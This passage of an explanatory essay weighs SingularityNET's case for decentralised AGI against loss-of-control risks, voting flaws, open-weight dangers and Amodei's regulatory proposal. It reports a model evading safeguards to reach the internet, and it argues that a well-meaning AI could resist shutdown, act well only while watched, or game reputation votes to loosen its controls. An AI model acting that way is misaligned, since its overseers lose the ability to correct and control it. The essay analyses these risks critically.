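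Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. If he was right, Adams's timing was good, but she had backed the wrong contender. She said in 2024 that SingularityNET's rivals were "years behind us", and in late 2025 she told Waters that SingularityNET was "the only credible AGI contender in the race". Around the same time, Hyperon reached Alpha 1, an early version for developers to experiment with, and Goertzel said that there was "still work to be done". No known result on any major test puts Hyperon level with the leading LLMs. Adams also wrote in 2024 that Zarqa had the potential to surpass ChatGPT, but there is no sign that it has done so.

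One could defend Adams by arguing that if LLMs can never become AGI, a company that builds better ones is not getting any closer to it, and SingularityNET could be ahead simply because its approach is the right one. This was a respectable position in 2024, but it needs some evidence that the approach can lead to AGI, such as a task that Hyperon can do and LLMs can't. SingularityNET had not demonstrated such a task by December 2026.

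## Does decentralisation answer the safety problem?

Decentralisation could make it harder for one company or state to own AGI, but it would not by itself make an AGI safe. Adams and Goertzel both make ownership central to their public case. SingularityNET's summits also included speakers who think the AGI itself is a bigger danger than who owns it.

### The argument for decentralising AGI

Goertzel has given the more complete version. He set out most of it to Web3 CMO Stories in Lisbon, and there is more detail in SoCal Linux Expo's *The Path to Robust deAGI*, the summary of a talk scheduled for March 2026. His argument runs roughly as follows:

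1. AGI will give enormous power to whoever controls it.
2. A single company or state would use that power for its own ends, and even a kind owner could lose it to bribery or force.
3. An AGI with open code, running on machines that belong to millions of people around the world, would have no single owner to corrupt or rob.
4. If many kinds of people supplied its training data and voted on its major upgrades, it would reflect a wider range of values.
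5. An open, decentralised AGI is therefore more likely to be good for humanity than a centralised one.

Adams's warning about three dangerous owners is a simpler form of the second step.

Most of this concerns concentration of power, the risk that whoever controls advanced AI gains lasting dominance over everyone else. Loss of control is a different risk, in which an advanced AI might pursue aims its makers did not intend and nobody might be able to stop it. A dictator with a perfectly obedient AGI would have no control problem but would still be a serious danger to everyone else, while a worldwide cooperative could share its AGI fairly and still be unable to control it.

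A minor example of the control problem has already occurred. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The same accident could have happened at a cooperative with a million members.

Goertzel said in Lisbon that decentralisation "isn't a panacea", and his plan includes ways for communities to audit an AGI and limit what it does. One of these is formal verification of smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. Goertzel said developers will be able to prove mathematically that a contract on ASI Chain meets its specification.

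A proof would be useful, but only for the parts of the system that people can specify. Suppose a contract lets an AI spend money only after three people approve. A proof could guarantee that no money moves without three approvals, but not that the AI told the approvers the truth.

### Yampolskiy's objection

Roman Yampolskiy, who had sat on the risk panel in Panama, argued at the Istanbul summit in October 2025 that humans would be unable to control a superintelligence. He spoke by video, and because the call had taken half an hour to set up, he asked the audience whether people who struggled with Zoom expected to control such a system.

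His serious argument, according to Mindplex's two accounts of the summit, was that nobody can fully explain what a complex AI model is doing, predict what a system much cleverer than people will do, or guarantee control over an agent that rewrites itself. He said that predicting such a system would require being about as clever as it is, and that a safety check on one version of a self-rewriting agent may not apply to the next. He thought even monitoring such a system might be beyond human understanding. He added that better governance cannot solve a technical problem, which directly challenges anyone who hopes to make AI safe mainly by changing who owns it.

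Yampolskiy also cited surveys in which only about a third of experts believed that control was possible. That figure depends heavily on what the surveys meant by "control". The lack of a safety guarantee also doesn't show that disaster is likely. Nobody can guarantee that an aeroplane won't crash, but people fly anyway because crashes are rare. The comparison is weaker for superintelligence, because engineers made flying safe by studying thousands of accidents, and humanity might not survive the first really bad accident with a superintelligence.

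If Yampolskiy is even partly right, decentralisation could make matters worse. David Wood, the SingularityNET adviser who wrote one of the accounts in Mindplex, described ASI Chain as "uncensorable" and beyond the control of any central gatekeeper. Those are good qualities if the gatekeeper is a tyrant. But the same design means that nobody can simply turn off an AGI running on the network if it starts doing harm.

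### Would a well-raised AI have any reason to do harm?

In the panel after Yampolskiy's talk, one member asked why developers don't just give AI the objective of serving humanity. Wood wrote that nobody knows how to program such an objective into the kinds of AI that now dominate, and that the whole panel had shown little grasp of Yampolskiy's arguments.

A more careful version of the panellist's idea is that an AI "raised" with good values, by many people over a long period, would have no motive to hurt anyone. This may be true of an AI whose values really are good, but it is hard to tell whether they are, because an AI that had learned to please its trainers would behave just as well while they were watching. Even good values can produce a motive to resist control. An AI that cares about hospital patients can't treat them while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people switching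 it off, including people who have spotted a mistake in its treatments.

Gregory Stock, a writer on technology and human biology, offered another reason for calm. He argued in Istanbul that AI won't destroy people because the two depend on each other, and that the real danger is human control. At present AI does need people to build its chips, run its power stations and repair its data centres. But many companies are trying to automate this kind of work, and the protection would weaken as they succeeded.

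Stock nevertheless joined Wood in defending the "precautionary" approach to AGI in the summit's main debate on risk, which Mihaela Ulieru of SingularityNET moderated. Goertzel and the philosopher Max More defended the "proactionary" approach. Mindplex lists the sides but gives none of the arguments. In Lisbon three weeks later, Goertzel said that under the precautionary principle, people should not do something if it could be dangerous. Under the proactionary principle, he said, they should weigh the downsides of acting against the downsides of not acting.

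Few people would object to weighing the harms of delaying AGI against the harms of building it. If AGI could cure major diseases, each year of delay would mean many preventable deaths, and a precautionary rule that ignored them would be a bad one. The disagreement is about irreversible mistakes. A society can end a delay after five years, but it may never regain control of an AGI once it has lost it. Someone who weighs both harms could therefore still favour a long delay if the chance of a permanent disaster is high enough.

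Goertzel remarked that neither of his opponents was really a "doomer", meaning someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity. Yampolskiy, who comes much closer to that view, spoke the next day, and the schedule left no time for questions after the talks. The summit deserves credit for inviting a severe critic, but it didn't have him debate the people he was criticising.

Wood wanted to ask Yampolskiy how to control developers before they build an AGI, which Wood considers an easier problem. Yampolskiy had pointed out that laws against computer viruses haven't stopped people writing them. Wood replies that governments never tried very hard, because their spy agencies found software flaws useful. He may be right about the spy agencies, but a project that invites anonymous contributors from every country also makes developers harder to control.

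### Can anyone recall an open system?

Once a developer publishes a powerful AI, anyone can copy it, and the developer can't get the copies back. This matters most for a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Someone who downloads an "open-weight" model can run it in private and train it further, which can remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

Goertzel acknowledged this danger when the podcast's host raised it. He said that al-Qaeda, or "whoever is your boogeyman of the year", could take an open AI, but he thought the benefits were larger because everyone's brains and ethics could help shape the system. He compared open AI development to physics, which scientists publish openly even though somebody might use it to build a bomb. He said that this has been good for humanity on the whole, and that the worst has not happened.

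An important difference between physics and AI, however, is that someone who reads a physics paper still needs rare materials, a factory and a skilled team to build a bomb, and governments watch all three. A capable AI can supply much of the skill itself. Physics also isn't completely open, since governments keep the detailed designs of nuclear weapons secret.

There is still a good case for open weights. Independent researchers can examine an open model directly, without a company's permission, and may find faults that the company missed or chose not to disclose. A hospital or a small country can rely on it without worrying that a foreign firm will cut off access. Defenders can use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. The danger of publishing a model depends on how much more harm people could do with it than without it, so one more model adds little danger if criminals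 can already get similar help elsewhere.

This last point favours openness for weak models but counts against it for the strongest. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can screen requests, ban users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic, which makes Claude, has paused the general release of its most advanced new models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. These classifiers do little good on an open model, because the user can delete them.

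Hyperon is not yet capable enough for this to be urgent. If it became the first AGI, as Adams and Goertzel hope, it would be the most capable model in the world, and the case for publishing it would be weaker than at any earlier stage.

### Who would win the votes?

Decentralised control also requires a way to make decisions, and the usual method, token voting, can let a few large holders dominate. This has happened at Uniswap, a crypto exchange, and Maker, a crypto lending project. Voters can also borrow tokens for a short time. In October 2020 a project called B.Protocol borrowed Maker tokens, used them to help pass a proposal that benefited it, and returned them.

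An invented example shows how much the voting rule matters. Suppose 100 people vote on whether to launch a new version of an AGI before its safety tests are finished. One of them, an investor, holds 40% of the tokens and wants to launch. The other 99 hold about 0.6% each.

| Voting rule | Investor's share of the vote | Smallest group that can win if everyone votes | Easiest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
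| One token, one vote | 40% | 18 people, including the investor | Buy or borrow tokens |
| One person, one vote | 1% | Any 51 people | Open fake accounts |
| Votes weighted by reputation | About 0.5% | 10 highly rated people | Trade good ratings |

Under token voting, the investor needs only 17 allies to outvote the other 82 people. Low turnout makes this worse. If 34 of the small holders don't vote, the investor wins alone, even if the other 65 all object.

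A one-person, one-vote rule removes this advantage, but a blockchain account costs almost nothing to open. The investor could create 100 extra accounts and control 101 votes out of 200. To prevent this, somebody has to check that each account belongs to a different person, and whoever checks has the power to decide who can vote.

SingularityNET's alternative is a reputation system. Goertzel said people and AIs on ASI Chain will rate each other, and that ratings from highly rated members will count for more. Suppose these ratings also determine voting power, so that ten veteran developers get ten votes each and the other 90 people, including the investor, get one each. The veterans would then hold 100 of the 190 votes. This could work well if they understand the safety tests better than anyone else. But they could also keep their power indefinitely by rating each other highly and newcomers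 badly, and the investor could pay for good ratings.

Letting AIs take part in the ratings is also risky. An AGI could give high marks to people who want fewer restrictions on it, and so gain influence over the votes that are supposed to keep it under control.

No voting rule can guarantee a wise decision. All 100 people could vote honestly to launch a system that turns out to be dangerous. Even if they all voted to wait, an outsider with a copy of the open code could launch it.

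At the Istanbul summit, Chris Berg, an economist at RMIT University in Melbourne, praised decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose members make decisions through a blockchain. Wood wanted to ask him for good real-world examples, since many early enthusiasts had become disappointed with DAOs, but there was no time, so he saved the question for the unconference. He concluded that "Decentralisation is hard!" after the app for proposing unconference sessions mixed up the time zones and the organisers used a sheet of paper on the wall instead.

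### Amodei's alternative

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a very different remedy, which is to pass laws that force AI developers to make their choices carefully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.

His plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out "rigorous, mandatory testing", as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes him. They could block a model's release or even its training if its safeguards were inadequate for its abilities.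 Companies would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

This addresses loss of control more directly than decentralisation does, because somebody would have the duty to look for danger and the authority to stop the work. It does much less about concentration of power. A few companies would still own the most powerful systems, and the government, one of Adams's three dangerous owners, would gain a veto over them. But the veto would not make the government an owner, just as the power to keep a medicine off the market does not enable a drug regulator to manufacture it. The greater worry is that a government might use its veto to favour a friendly company over the others.

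Amodei's company also shows why voluntary restraint may not be enough. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), though he says it may get longer. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which he calls substantial in such a close race. Adams could fairly reply that a company under commercial pressure chose a much weaker rule than the one its chief executive recommends. That supports her distrust of Big Tech, but a law would fix weak rules more reliably than a token would.

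The two approaches could be combined to some extent. Outside testers could read SingularityNET's code without asking permission, which is an advantage over closed companies. A government could also block training while it took place in large data centres, because these are easy to find. If the AGI ran on millions of small machines around the world, as Goertzel wants, there would be nobody the government could order to stop it.

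### Have the summits influenced anyone else?

No government or leading AI company is known to have changed a policy because of either summit. The Istanbul event was small, with 228 attendees according to the SingularityNET Foundation's registration page, *Beneficial AGI Summit & Unconference 2025*.

The most impressive political work described at the summit began outside it. In Istanbul, Jerome Glenn of The Millennium Project described a report on governing the transition to AGI, which urged the UN General Assembly to act quickly. A council of the assembly's former presidents had commissioned the report in 2024 and formally accepted it in May 2025, five months before the summit. Glenn had been struggling to interest the UN when he spoke in Panama, so he had clearly made progress since, but nothing connects that progress to the Panama meeting.

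Wood is the clearest case of someone whose thinking changed. In *An audacious singularity analogy*, Wood (2025) writes that conversations in Istanbul sharpened his ideas. He now compares safe AI to clean energy, which people will switch to willingly once it is cheaper or better. He suggests that AI on ASI Chain could be safer in this way, though he warns that transparency is no "silver bullet". The idea is attractive, but SingularityNET would first have to build something that developers preferred to the leading LLMs. Wood was already an adviser to SingularityNET, so he is hardly an outsider.

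Yampolskiy does not seem to have changed his mind. In April 2026 he was still arguing that humanity had lost the battle to control superintelligence, and urging developers to turn to narrow AI instead (Singju Post, 2026). Goertzel has also defended decentralised acceleration to a sceptical audience, in a debate with Shapira on AI doom titled *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, but it is unclear how many listeners he persuaded.

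BGI Nexus, a SingularityNET community programme that Goertzel promoted in Istanbul, may have had more practical effects. It gives grants to beneficial AI projects without asking for repayment or shares. In one round, BGI Nexus put 25 proposals to a public vote. Each voter saw eight pairs and picked the better proposal in each, judging them on impact, innovation, and ethics and safety. Comparing two proposals is easier than ranking 25, but there are 300 possible pairs, so it would take at least 38 voters to compare every pair once.

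Without a known list of the winners, it is hard to say what the money achieved. A separate hackathon under the BGI name featured six projects, including one to reduce polarisation on social media and another to keep young people safe online. Both aims are worthwhile, but neither project would show whether anyone can control a decentralised AGI.

IT Brief UK gives more detail about some grants from Deep Funding, SingularityNET's older programme. It lists $70,000 for Nils Kakoseos in Sweden to work on "ternary sheaf networks", and $27,000 for Seb Wiechers in the Netherlands to prepare material for teaching LLMs to write MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language. The judges considered how well each proposal fit SingularityNET's own technology, so these grants mostly brought outside developers into the project.
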